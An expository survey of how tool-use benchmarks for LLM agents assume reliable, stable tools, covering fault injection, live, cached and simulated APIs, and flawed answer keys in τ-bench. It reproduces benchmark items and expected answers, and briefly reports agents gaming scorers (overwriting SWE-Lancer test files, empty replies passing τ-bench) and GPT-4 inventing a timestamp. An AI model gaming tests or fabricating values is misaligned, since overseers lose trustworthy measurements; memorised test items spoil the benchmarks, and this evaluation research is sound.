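# Realism and stability assumptions in benchmarks for LLM agents that use tools

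## What a tool-use benchmark measures and what it holds fixed

A large language model on its own only produces text. To look up an order or book a flight, it needs a tool. A tool is a function or service that the model can call, and it has a name, a description, parameters and a returned result. A model that works through a task by calling tools is an agent. A tool-use benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, together with tools and a scoring rule, for comparing agents.

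In most tool-use benchmarks, every tool is available, returns correct data, behaves as its description states and stays the same from run to run. Real services time out, return stale records and change their formats, so an agent's score may overstate how well it would do with them. The size of the overstatement depends on which of the four conditions fails and whether the agent can notice the failure.

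### The agent loop

A run starts with a user's request. The model reads it along with descriptions of the available tools, then writes either a reply or a tool call, which names a tool and gives values for its parameters. The software around the model, called the harness, passes the call to the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another reply or call, and this continues until the task ends.

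Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, simulate customer service at an online shop and an airline. One of their shop tasks, slightly simplified here, shows the loop at work. A customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and asks how much money she will get back. The agent makes four calls:

1. `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, with her name and the postcode 80217, returns the customer ID `mei_davis_8935`.
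2. `get_user_details`, with that ID, returns her profile, including her order numbers and the credit card on file.
3. `get_order_details`, with order #W2890441, returns an order marked "delivered" that contains the bottle, its item number and its price, $54.04.
4. `return_delivered_order_items`, with the order number, the item number and the card, changes the order's status to "return requested". The shop's policy tells the agent to get the customer's confirmation before this call.

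The agent then tells Mei Davis that $54.04 will go back to her card. Each call after the first uses something from an earlier result, so a wrong item number in the order details becomes a wrong argument in the return. The chance of a fault also grows with each call. If each of the four calls had an independent 5% chance of going wrong, about 19% of runs would contain at least one fault (1 − 0.95⁴).

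The harness also affects the outcome. It may retry a failed call or shorten a long result before the model reads it, so a score reflects both the model and the harness. For this reason, *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 191 long tasks, gives every model the same harness, environment and tools. Differences in how the agents work can then come only from the models.

### Matching the call and checking the final state

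One of the two usual ways to score a run is to compare the model's call with a reference call. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, do this with abstract syntax trees. The scorer breaks the call into its function name, parameter names and values, and compares these with the reference. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), a call still passes if its arguments are in a different order, but fails if a value has the wrong type.

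In an item reproduced in full on Inspect Evals' *BFCL* page, a user describes a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has one tool, `calc_binomial_probability`, and the expected call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. This item comes from a group of categories in which the scorer also ran the call. The maintainers have since retired those categories from the leaderboard, according to release notes mirrored by SourceForge (2025). In a summary for lay readers, Patil and colleagues explain that checking the structure of a call, "rather than running every tool for real", lets the benchmark cover thousands of functions. In the refund example, this kind of scoring would check whether the model wrote the return call with the right order, item and card. What the shop's system then did with the call would not affect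 the score.

The other way is to let the agent finish and then inspect the result. In τ-bench, the reward for a run is the product of two numbers, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information, such as the string "54.04". According to the τ-bench paper, the agent may look things up in any order and as often as it likes, provided that it makes the right changes to the database. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) describes τ-bench as stricter, requiring the agent to match a single predetermined sequence of actions. τ-bench's scoring can also be too lenient, since an agent that files the return without asking Mei Davis to confirm breaks the shop's policy and still gets full marks.

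Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a pass^1 of 0.75, but a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 0.54. In June 2024 the best model tested, GPT-4o, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was below 25%. All the variation between trials came from random sampling in the agent and in the language model that played the customer, because the tools' database responded identically every time.

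### Clean and perturbed environments

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the environment as a transition rule, P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a state contains: what the user really wants, the code behind every tool, and whether each service is healthy. The agent observes none of this directly and has only the conversation, the tool descriptions and the results so far.

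Under the clean rule, P0, a valid call to tool f with arguments x always returns the documented output for the current state, T_f(s, x). For example, a request for order #W2890441 returns that order as stored in the database. Under a perturbed rule, Ph, some valid calls produce a different result. A perturbation is any deliberate change to the tools, their results, their descriptions or the user's request. Fault injection means deliberately making a tool fail or return incorrect results during a test.

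Tools return errors under P0 as well, but in response to invalid calls, whereas under Ph a valid call can also go wrong. Under P0, for example, if an agent in τ-bench tries to use a card that is not in the customer's profile, the tool correctly returns "Error: payment not found", and the agent has to correct its own mistake.

Running the same agent under both rules gives a clean score and a perturbed score. Two measures compare them:

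- drop = clean score − perturbed score, in percentage points
- retention = perturbed score ÷ clean score

Drop and retention can rank agents differently. Suppose one agent falls from a clean score of 80% to 60%, and another from 40% to 25%. The stronger agent has the larger drop (20 points against 15) but also the higher retention (75% against 62.5%). Both figures are hard to interpret without the clean score.

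Tian and colleagues use the difference between the two scores for a fixed policy, meaning an agent that chooses actions the same way in both conditions. This requires the same harness in both. If the harness retries every timeout without telling the model, the service may follow Ph while the model receives responses close to P0, and the drop then reflects the harness as much as the model. The perturbed task must also be solvable, meaning the agent can still complete it with the information and actions available to it. If a fault makes the right answer unreachable, every agent fails and the drop does not measure how well any of them copes.

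### Five assumptions in one refund

P0 combines several assumptions about tools, and the scoring rule adds one about the task itself. Each can fail while the others hold.

The simplest assumption is that the tool returns a result at all. A call to `get_order_details` might time out, but the agent can see the timeout or error code and try again. A timeout while requesting a product return is harder to handle, because the shop may have recorded the request before the connection broke. The agent would then be retrying on an order already marked "return requested". Sometimes the agent receives no message: Zhou and colleagues cite the agent framework LangChain, where a client with the default settings can wait forever for a slow tool.

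The result also has to be true and complete. Suppose `get_order_details` returns a price of $45.04 instead of $54.04. This is a silent error, a wrong, stale or incomplete result that looks correct. The agent files the right return but quotes the wrong amount, and it fails under τ-bench's rule because "54.04" never appears in its messages. If the customer's profile omitted her latest order, the agent might tell her that she never bought a bottle. It could catch some of these errors by checking a second source, but in the clean setting that call is unnecessary.

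A tool's documentation can be wrong even when its data are right. The return tool's description asks for `payment_method_id`, but if the shop has renamed that parameter `refund_method_id`, an agent that follows the description will make a call that fails. Or if the shop has switched its prices from dollars to cents, the bottle's price will arrive as 5404 and the agent will promise Mei Davis a refund of $5,404. This mismatch between a tool's documentation and its current behaviour is contract drift. Tian and colleagues call it "specification drift" and attribute it to stale documentation and version changes.

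Benchmark designers also assume that the world is stable between runs and during each run. If nobody resets the database after a test, the next run starts with a bottle that the customer has already returned. During a run, a human clerk might process the return just after the agent has read the order, leaving the agent to act on an outdated record. A later version of the benchmark, τ²-bench, allows a limited form of such change. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the simulated customer in τ²-bench's telecom tasks can also call tools, so the state can change without any action by the agent.

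Finally, the task and its answer key have to be correct. Yao and colleagues point out that if the instructions do not specify a payment method, the simulated customer may choose a different one in each trial. If the answer key names the credit card and the customer chooses something else, an agent that does exactly what the customer asked will be marked wrong. Flawed instructions caused 4 of the 40 failed GPT-4o runs they examined by hand.

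### What BFCL and τ-bench assume

BFCL has had four versions, and their assumptions differ. According to PyPI's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* page, version 1 introduced syntax-tree matching, version 2 added "live" data, version 3 added tasks with several turns of conversation, and version 4 added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format. "Live" means that users contributed the examples, not that the tools are running services.

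In the single-turn categories that *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) examines, no call needs the output of another, so a faulty result could not affect another call. Version 3 comes closer to the refund example. *LoopTool* (2025) reports that it has 3,951 single-turn and 1,000 multi-turn cases, and that the scorer executes the calls in the multi-turn cases and compares the state of the backend after each turn. The multi-turn categories that *Prefix Executability* (2026) samples include one with a missing function and one with a missing parameter. These two categories test whether a model notices that something is missing, but the functions that are present still work.

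| Assumption | BFCL | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| A valid call returns a result | Does not arise where the scorer only matches calls; holds in version 3's multi-turn tasks; depends on an outside service in version 4's web search | Holds: tools are Python functions acting on a local database |
| The result is true and complete | As above | Holds: results come from the same database that the scorer checks |
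| Documentation matches behaviour | Holds: the scorer judges calls against the descriptions | Holds: the designers wrote the tools and descriptions together |
| The world is stable | Holds, except in version 4's web search | Holds: transitions are the same in every trial, and only the agent's calls change the database |
| Task and answer key are right | Assumed; the maintainers have published many corrections | Assumed; the designers ran each shop task more than 40 times to look for flaws |

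In their own comparison, Tian and colleagues also find none of five kinds of fault (specification drift, invocation errors, execution failures, output drift and conflict between sources) in τ-bench or in BFCL versions 1 to 3. BFCL version 4, which they do not cover, is only partly stable, because its web-search tests use SerpAPI, a commercial search service, and the documentation explains how to substitute another. Two laboratories that run the same test on different days, or with different search engines, could therefore give their models different evidence. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) lists web search as one of six parts of the version 4 results, alongside memory, multi-turn, live, non-live and irrelevance tests, so an overall BFCL score mixes tasks that make different assumptions.

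τ-bench is stable by design. Its designers aimed for the simplest possible databases, tools and policies, because simplicity keeps them consistent with one another and makes it possible to check for the one correct outcome with a mechanical rule. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) notes that the benchmark is much simpler than real business software. *T1-Bench* (2026) is also deliberately stable, with deterministic data and tools so that others can reproduce its results. *ParaTool* (2026) recounts that an earlier benchmark, ToolBench, relied on real online services, which went offline, hit usage limits or changed their formats.

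### ToolSandbox as an early exception

ToolSandbox, a benchmark by Lu and colleagues at Apple with 1,032 test scenarios and 34 tools, had already relaxed some of these conditions. Its main addition was state dependence, in which whether one tool works depends on a setting that another tool controls. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. A correct call to `send_message` returns a connection error, and the agent has to work out the cause, call `set_cellular_service` and try again. In a harder variant, the phone is in low battery mode, which the agent must switch off before it can restore the service.

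Other scenarios add unneeded tools as distractions, replace tool and parameter names with less informative ones, or remove parameter descriptions. Some withhold a tool that the task requires, and the agent should then recognise that it cannot complete the task and stop.

Lu and colleagues score each run using milestones, events that must happen, and minefields, events that must not. The score measures how closely the run matches the milestones, from 0 to 1, and falls to 0 if a minefield event occurs. One task requires the current time but provides no tool for finding it. GPT-4 made up a time and passed it to `timestamp_diff`, which calculates the interval between two times, and so scored 0.

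The connection error in the messaging task resembles an injected fault because a well-formed call fails. But the error is accurate, and its cause stays the same until the agent removes it with its tools. An agent can do well on such tasks by trusting everything its tools return, but that agent would quote Mei Davis the wrong refund when the price in her order is wrong.

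## Live, recorded and simulated tools

The source of a benchmark's tools partly determines whether an agent can safely trust them. Designers can connect the agent to real online services, replay recorded responses, or simulate the services with code or another language model.

The choice between live, recorded and simulated tools affects two kinds of stability. A benchmark's scores are stable if the same agent would get about the same score next month. Its world is stable if its tools never fail, return wrong data or change. τ-bench has both, but a benchmark can have stable scores without a stable world. If τ-bench's order tool timed out on the first call of every run and worked on the second, scores would still be stable because every agent would face the same fault. Benchmarks that use live services often have neither.

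### The decay of ToolBench

*ToolLLM* (2023) introduced ToolBench, a set of training data and test tasks covering more than 16,000 real APIs. An API lets other software use an online service, and each one serves as a tool in ToolBench. ChatGPT wrote the tasks, and an automatic evaluator scored the agents. Outside developers owned the APIs and could change or withdraw them at any time.

In early 2024, Guo, Cheng and colleagues tried to reproduce some of the published scores (*StableToolBench*, 2024). On one group of tasks, the pass rate of ToolLLaMA, a model trained on ToolBench's data, fell from the original 57.0% to 34.0%, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 54.5% to 53.2%. Both models used depth-first search, which lets an agent back out of a dead end and try another branch. The drift reversed the two models' ranking, taking ToolLLaMA from 2.5 points ahead to 19 points behind.

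The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo write a test call for each of 16,464 APIs, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. This low rate overstates how much the services had decayed, because 4,247 of the failures came from errors in how ToolBench had processed the documentation. About 30% of the APIs had other problems, including 2,426 that could not connect, 1,058 that refused authorisation, 583 that no longer existed and 591 that had changed their parameters (contract drift).

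ToolBench's evaluator was also unstable. It used GPT-3.5 to classify each task as solvable or unsolvable, and any task classified as unsolvable counted as a pass. Guo and colleagues ran the same 200 tasks three times with depth-first search and three times with chain-of-thought, in which the agent follows a single line of steps. GPT-3.5 classified 116 to 132 tasks as solvable in the depth-first runs and 151 to 168 in the chain-of-thought runs. Depth-first search therefore had a much higher pass rate (46.5–55.0% against 31.5–37.5%), although the evaluator found only about 20 solved answers in every run. The fall in ToolLLaMA's score could have come from the services, the evaluator or both.

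### StableToolBench's cache, simulator and filter

StableToolBench keeps ToolBench's tasks but places a virtual server between the agent and the APIs. The server handles each call in up to three steps:

1. It looks for an identical call, with the same tool and arguments, in a cache of earlier responses.
2. If there is none, it tries the real API.
3. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo simulates a response from the documentation and up to five real examples.

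The server then saves any new response and reuses it for identical calls. By February 2024 the cache held 164,980 responses. It answered about 97% of calls from four agents whose earlier runs had helped fill it, but only 76–91% of calls from agents with newer models. New agents therefore depend more on live and simulated responses, so the benchmark is least stable for the agents that people most want to compare.

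Guo and colleagues used three language models to filter out impossible tasks, and kept 765 of 1,100. The models' judgements of solvability matched human judgements on 71–82% of a sample, so the filter probably kept some impossible tasks and discarded some possible ones. The researchers also replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 Turbo as the evaluator of answers.

The researchers tested the new design by switching off some of the working tools. When agents called the APIs directly, scores fell considerably as more tools went down. With the virtual server, GPT-4 Turbo using depth-first search scored 73.2% with no outages and 74.2% with half of the tools switched off. The server sent the failed calls to the simulator, so the agent never saw an outage. The result is good evidence that the virtual server keeps scores stable, but it doesn't measure how well GPT-4 Turbo copes with failing tools.

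The simulated tools are also more reliable than the real ones. Guo and colleagues prompt GPT-4 Turbo to leave the error field empty and, if the real examples are mostly error messages, to write a useful response anyway. They explain that the response does not have to be true, so a simulated weather API only needs to give a reasonable temperature. When three people compared real and simulated responses from 70 APIs, they could not reliably tell which were real.

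Plausible answers are enough to test whether an agent can choose and combine tools. They are less suitable for testing whether it checks its facts, because two simulated sources may disagree for no reason. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) describes language models used as simulators as prone to hallucinating and tracking state inconsistently. In the refund example, the simulator might accept Mei Davis's return and then, on the next call, still show her order as "delivered".

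### MirrorAPI and the limits of imitation

A year later, in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, to imitate real APIs. They collected responses by calling each available API 200 times and had GPT-4o write additional examples. They trained the model on 95,272 pairs of requests and responses from 7,437 APIs.

The table gives MirrorAPI's results in its default mode on three measures of fidelity. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and cosine similarity compares numerical representations of their meaning. Both are on a scale up to 100. For the third measure, GPT-4o rated from 1 to 10 how well each response followed the documentation and the request.

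| Test calls | BLEU | Cosine similarity | GPT-4o's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful calls to APIs in the training data | 74.2–86.3 | 88.7–94.2 | 8.6–8.8 |
| Successful calls to new APIs | 35.6 | 69.9 | 6.9 |
| Failed calls to new APIs | 89.9 | 94.1 | 8.3 |

MirrorAPI imitates APIs it has seen much better than it imitates new ones. Even on successful calls to new APIs, its BLEU score was well above the 13.4 scored by GPT-4o, which had no special training, although OpenAI's o1-preview got a higher rating on those calls (7.7). MirrorAPI's high scores on failed calls probably reflect how similar error messages are across APIs. None of the three measures is good at detecting a single wrong fact. For example, a response with the wrong price for Mei Davis's bottle would share nearly all its words with the correct response.

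Guo and colleagues also ran agents on 158 tasks using real APIs, APIs simulated by MirrorAPI, and APIs simulated by GPT-4o. Pass rates with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real APIs, while those with GPT-4o were much lower. But they had first removed every task in which a real API malfunctioned, so the comparison covers only working APIs.

MirrorAPI's training data include around 10,000 failed calls caused by missing or incorrect parameters, but Guo and colleagues filtered out other failures, along with responses that contradicted the documentation. The model therefore had little chance to learn about outages or APIs that no longer match their documentation. They acknowledge that MirrorAPI does not cover connection failures and suggest adding them by hand.

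Removing API failures can also change which agent scores higher. In StableToolBench's results from May 2024, GPT-4 scored 58.5% with depth-first search and 48.2% with chain-of-thought. When a version of MirrorAPI supplied the responses, GPT-4o scored 30.9% with depth-first search and 32.0% with chain-of-thought. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the models and evaluators differ. But Guo and colleagues think depth-first search's advantage shrank because fewer APIs failed, which gave it fewer chances to benefit from trying again.

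Simulating services with code avoids invented answers, but the code must match the real service. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checks simulated tools from the workplace app Lark against 50 real interactions, half of them failures. A simulation that relied only on the documentation returned generic error messages instead of Lark's own error codes, so an agent tested on it would learn nothing from them about what had gone wrong. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests language models as simulators by comparing the changes they predict with the output of a program.

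*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) simulates in code 809 tools from 35 services, including Gmail, Slack and Stripe. Every task starts from its own saved database, and the same actions always have the same result, which rules out random outages. The tasks are still difficult. In November 2026, the best combination of model and harness, GPT-6 Astra with OpenHands, succeeded in 70.0% of attempts.

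### LiveMCP-101 and answers that change

Yin, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *LiveMCP-101* that benchmarks with static tools cannot fully show how agents perform when responses change over time. One task in their benchmark asks for the five most recently opened unresolved issues in the Kubernetes software project, and a fixed answer key could be wrong by the next day. The benchmark has 101 tasks and 260 live tools, which the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services.

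Each task has an execution plan, which lists the necessary tool calls and includes code to extract the answer. For the Kubernetes task, the plan is to search for open issues, sort them by date, take the first five and write them to a file. During a test, a reference agent follows the plan exactly while the agent being tested runs at the same time. The tested agent sees only the user's request and the available tools, and it can take a different route from the plan. A language model then compares the two agents' outputs and gives a score from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as success.

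Experts spent about 120 hours revising the plans and validated each task in at least three runs. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored highest of the 18 models tested, with 58.4% overall and 39.0% on the hardest tasks. The automatic scores agreed closely with human experts' scores on a sample of 30 tasks.

Running the two agents together solves the problem of changing answers, but not unreliable tools. If the issue tracker returned the same outdated list to both agents, their answers would match and the tested agent would pass. If it timed out for the tested agent alone, that agent might fail through bad luck. If the service renamed a parameter, the plan could stop working.

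Another approach is to choose questions whose answers rarely change. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) uses the live web because a few locally hosted sites would not realistically test an agent's ability to find information. Its tasks ask for facts that appear on several sites and generally stay the same, but the paper warns that its scoring scripts may still break.

### Measured drift on the live web

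*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence that scores drift as live web pages change. Its 77 tasks include finding products and planning trips, and its scorer checks an agent's claims against the current versions of the pages the agent cites. The researchers scored the same saved answers three times. The average score fell from 69.0% at first to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30 days, as prices, review counts and other details on the pages changed.

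They also did fresh runs of three agents on two dates 30 days apart and scored each run promptly. The scores showed no systematic decline, and the agents' overall ranking did not change. On individual tasks, 87.4% of the pairwise orderings between agents stayed the same. A live benchmark can therefore give fairly stable comparisons over a month if all agents are run and scored at about the same time. Testing three agents over one month is not enough to show that this holds for longer periods.

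Over longer periods, some tasks stop working. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of tasks from Mind2Web, an earlier web benchmark, expired within a year. Repairing such tasks can create differences between versions of a benchmark. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), the developers of one agent left out 55 tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark as "impossible", although many were only difficult, and another group rewrote tasks in ways that made them easier. WebVoyager scores from the two groups would therefore be based on different tasks.

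*RMSWeb* (2026) deals with drift by testing all its models within the same period and moving expired travel dates into the future. One dictionary site still needed a separate run, because its bot defences reacted to the browser identity that the agent used on other sites. A low score on such a site may result more from these defences than from the agent's ability.

### Recordings and the problem of new routes

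Recording live services and replaying their responses preserves real data and prevents drift. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) had agents complete tasks on 121 live MCP servers and saved the successful runs. They then tested 24 models on 750 of these tasks using only the saved responses. The score depends on whether an agent produces the same effects as the original run, such as creating a file or retrieving a particular value. In July 2026 the best model reached about 51% on pass^3.

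The main weakness of a recording is that it covers only calls somebody has already made. In DynamicMCPBench, an agent can change the order of some steps or make extra calls, but a call with no close match in the recording returns an error. An agent that finds a new, valid solution therefore fails. To the agent, the error looks like a broken tool, so the recording can add faults that the real service never had. Kamiński and colleagues accept this limitation because live scoring would make results depend on the test date. They periodically rerun the original solutions on the live servers to find tasks that have gone out of date.

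Other benchmarks treat missing recordings differently. *Beyond Task Success* returns a "replay miss" message, which at least distinguishes a gap in the recording from a failure of the service. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) finds the eight most similar recorded calls and uses them to guide a simulated response. Its main cache contains only real data, whereas StableToolBench saves simulated responses alongside real ones. *GroupTravelBench* also logs the missing calls so that researchers can make them on the real service later.

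### Gaia2 and a world that keeps moving

In all these designs, the world usually pauses while the agent thinks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools in which time continues to pass. Emails arrive and friends change their plans during a run, whether or not the agent has finished its last step. *ARE* (2025), the paper on the underlying platform, explains that such events change the state of the world independently of the agent.

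Gaia2 has 800 core scenarios, which test abilities such as searching, handling ambiguous requests and adapting to events. Another 320 scenarios are variants of a smaller set of 160. Half of the variants add faults and distractions, and half replace apps with other agents. The scorer uses a reference solution to check every action that changes the world, but the agent can look up information freely.

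In the Time scenarios, an agent has to act at the right moment. In one, it must message several colleagues about who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The model's thinking time counts, so a slow model can choose the right action and still miss the deadline. Froger and colleagues therefore ran these scenarios again with thinking time removed.

| Model (results published February 2026) | Time, normal | Time, thinking time removed | Noise |
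|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.0% | 34.4% | 35.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1% | 26.7% | 27.7% |

GPT-5 at high effort had the best overall score, 42.1%, but completed none of the Time scenarios under normal conditions. At minimal effort it completed 5.2% of them, but scored only 31.9% on ordinary sequences of actions, compared with 69.2% at high effort. A benchmark whose environment pauses while the agent reasons would show the benefit of longer reasoning but not the lower score on Time scenarios.

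The Noise scenarios inject random tool failures, change how some tools accept calls, and add irrelevant events such as spam. Most models scored below 20%. Subtracting these scores from a model's other scores does not give a drop in the sense used here, because the published table has no clean scores for the same 160 scenarios. The three kinds of perturbation also occur together, so the scores don't show which one caused a failure.

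Gaia2 deliberately simulates a changing world, but its way of measuring models is mostly stable. Its designers control the events in that world. They also pause the simulated clock while waiting for a model to respond, then move it forward by the generation time, so that outages at the model's provider don't distort the results. The Time score is less stable because it depends on how quickly the provider runs the model, so faster computers could raise it without any change to the model.

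### Repeatability, realism and recorded faults

Comparing two agents requires repeatable conditions, or at least testing both at the same time. The same applies to measuring how much a perturbation lowers an agent's score, because if a live service happens to fail during the perturbed run, the effect of that failure is counted in the drop. Repeatability also matters for pass^k, because with live services a difference between two attempts could come from the tools rather than the agent.

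Researchers need live services to find out how often tools fail, what their errors look like and which changes nobody thought to simulate. ToolBench's designers, for example, did not plan the changes to 591 of its parameters. But live services are a poor way to measure how an agent responds to such changes. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that websites change slowly, so researchers would have to repeat their tests over long periods, and the correct answers might change in the meantime.

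A benchmark can use live tools and still exclude their failures from its scores. In EverydayBench, Huang and colleagues discarded any attempt interrupted by a timeout or execution error and retried until one finished without either. This is reasonable for comparing the quality of finished work, but the score leaves out some of the unreliability that a user would experience.

A recorded environment can replay faults, but an ordinary cache can make a brief fault permanent. StableToolBench's cache keeps some error responses and identifies each response by the tool and its arguments, so identical calls always get identical answers. If it stored a timeout from a two-second fault, every later retry would time out too, and the task might no longer be solvable.

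To avoid this, the recording has to preserve the sequence of responses as well as their content. For `get_order_details`, it could store a timeout for the first call and the correct order details for the second. It would also have to track the agent's changes, so that the order's status is correct after a return. For silent errors, it would also need to include the true value. Otherwise, a recording that contains a wrong price would reward an agent for repeating the mistake and penalise one that found the correct price.

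## Errors in the benchmark itself

Even the clean setting can contain faults. A tool may not work as described, an answer key may reward the wrong action, or the computer running the test may stop a program before it finishes. These faults are in effect perturbations that nobody chose or measured. They usually affect clean and perturbed runs alike, so comparing the two scores does not reveal them.

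### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

τ-bench's airline tasks are a well-documented case. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every task by hand and corrected the answer keys of 24 of the 50. The airline's policy, for example, lets an agent compensate a customer for a delay only after changing or cancelling the booking. In one task the customer wants neither, but the key issues a $150 certificate anyway, so an agent that follows the policy fails. Another key charges for two bags that should have been free. The shop tasks contain similar errors, including one in a different task about Mei Davis's order #W2890441. The shop only allows exchanges for a different version of a product, but the key exchanges item 8069050545 for itself.

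The auditors also found the customer's instructions too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. In one case, the customer has to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one of them. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors in the data capped scores at roughly 70% for the airline tasks and 92% for the shop tasks.

The 24 corrections vary in importance. One only deletes searches and a calculation from the answer key, and those steps could not have made a correct agent fail because τ-bench compares final databases. At least one correction is debatable. A customer claims that a cancellation was approved by phone, and in the new key the agent cancels the booking, apparently on the customer's word alone.

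The corrections still changed the results considerably:

| Model (results published December 2025) | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 moves from last place to first and leads Qwen3 by 20 points. Part of the rise may come from the rewritten instructions, which can make a task easier as well as fairer. The six points between the models in the original results could easily be due to chance, because those scores average three runs of only 50 tasks.

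Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, audited the same 50 tasks before learning of this work. They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those where stronger agents did relatively worse. They found 25 flawed tasks: nine with answer keys that contradict the policy, eight with ambiguous instructions, and eight with database or grading errors. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changes only the price. In another, a flight's date in the reservation differs from its date in the database. Agents can therefore encounter broken tools and contradictory data even in τ-bench's clean setting.

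The two audits both flag 20 of the 50 tasks but disagree on 9, so deciding which tasks are flawed is partly a matter of judgement. When Kirgis and colleagues left out the 25 tasks they had flagged, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply a pass^5 of 1.6% on the flagged tasks (2 × 20.8 − 40.0). Some of this difference arises because the researchers started their search with tasks that agents had failed, although they then checked the tasks by hand.

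### Effects on calibration, consistency and robustness

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared results on all 50 airline tasks with results on the 26 that Cuadron and colleagues had not corrected. The smaller set is cleaner, though Kirgis and colleagues found flaws in five of its tasks. On the 26 tasks, accuracy rose for all agents and calibration improved for nearly all, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. The definitions of these measures partly explain the difference.

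Calibration measures how well an agent's confidence matches its success rate. The researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task, then grouped the results by confidence. The calibration score is

P_cal = 1 − Σ_b (n_b / N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

where group b contains n_b of the N results, ȳ_b is its success rate and c̄_b is its average confidence. Suppose an agent reports 80% confidence on each of 50 tasks and handles 40 of them correctly. Its confidence matches its success rate, so it should score 1. But if 20 of the keys are wrong and the agent handled 16 of those tasks correctly, the scorer will mark only 24 tasks as successes. The measured success rate is then 48%, and the calibration score falls to 1 − |0.48 − 0.80| = 0.68. The agent looks overconfident because it was right and the key was wrong.

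Outcome consistency for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. It is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that takes the correct action every time will always fail, and so count as perfectly consistent. Removing that task can lower the agent's average consistency. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for these 26 tasks shows accuracy of up to 83.1% and calibration of up to 0.93, compared with up to 58.8% and 0.74 on the university's page for all 50 tasks. Outcome consistency averages 0.52 on both pages, although they may not cover exactly the same agents.

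Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as retention, the perturbed score divided by the clean score, capped at 1. Flawed tasks that agents always fail lower both scores by the same proportion, so they leave retention unchanged but shrink the drop between the scores. Suppose a fault lowers an agent's score from 80% to 60% on 25 sound tasks, and the agent always fails another 25 flawed ones. Over all 50 tasks, its score falls from 40% to 30%. Retention is 75% either way, but the drop halves from 20 points to 10, which makes the fault look less harmful than it is.

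### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Wrong answer keys can also let agents pass when they should fail. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist based on two conditions. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task exactly when it has the ability the task is meant to test. It has outcome validity if the scorer passes an agent exactly when it has completed the task. Of ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity.

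τ-bench again provides a striking example. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns only empty responses passes. This agent scored 38% overall, ahead of a GPT-4o agent at 35%. Such tasks are a particular problem for fault injection, because an agent that gives up at the first tool error can pass them too.

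Zhu and colleagues estimated the size of several other errors:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software development) | Agents can overwrite the files used to test their work | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests vary the numbers in the inputs but not their shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
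| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | For one type of attack, the scorer looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |
| WebArena (use of websites) | The scorer accepts answers with irrelevant additions and some empty answers | 1.4–5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (use of a computer) | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks in the Chrome browser | 28 points too low on the Chrome tasks for one agent |

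The checklist recommends specifying tool versions, clearing leftover data between tasks, freezing the environment at release, and providing an automatic solver to help show that the tasks are set up correctly. It also advises designers to detect interruptions to outside services and stop the evaluation when one occurs. Like EverydayBench's retries, this keeps outages from affecting the score.

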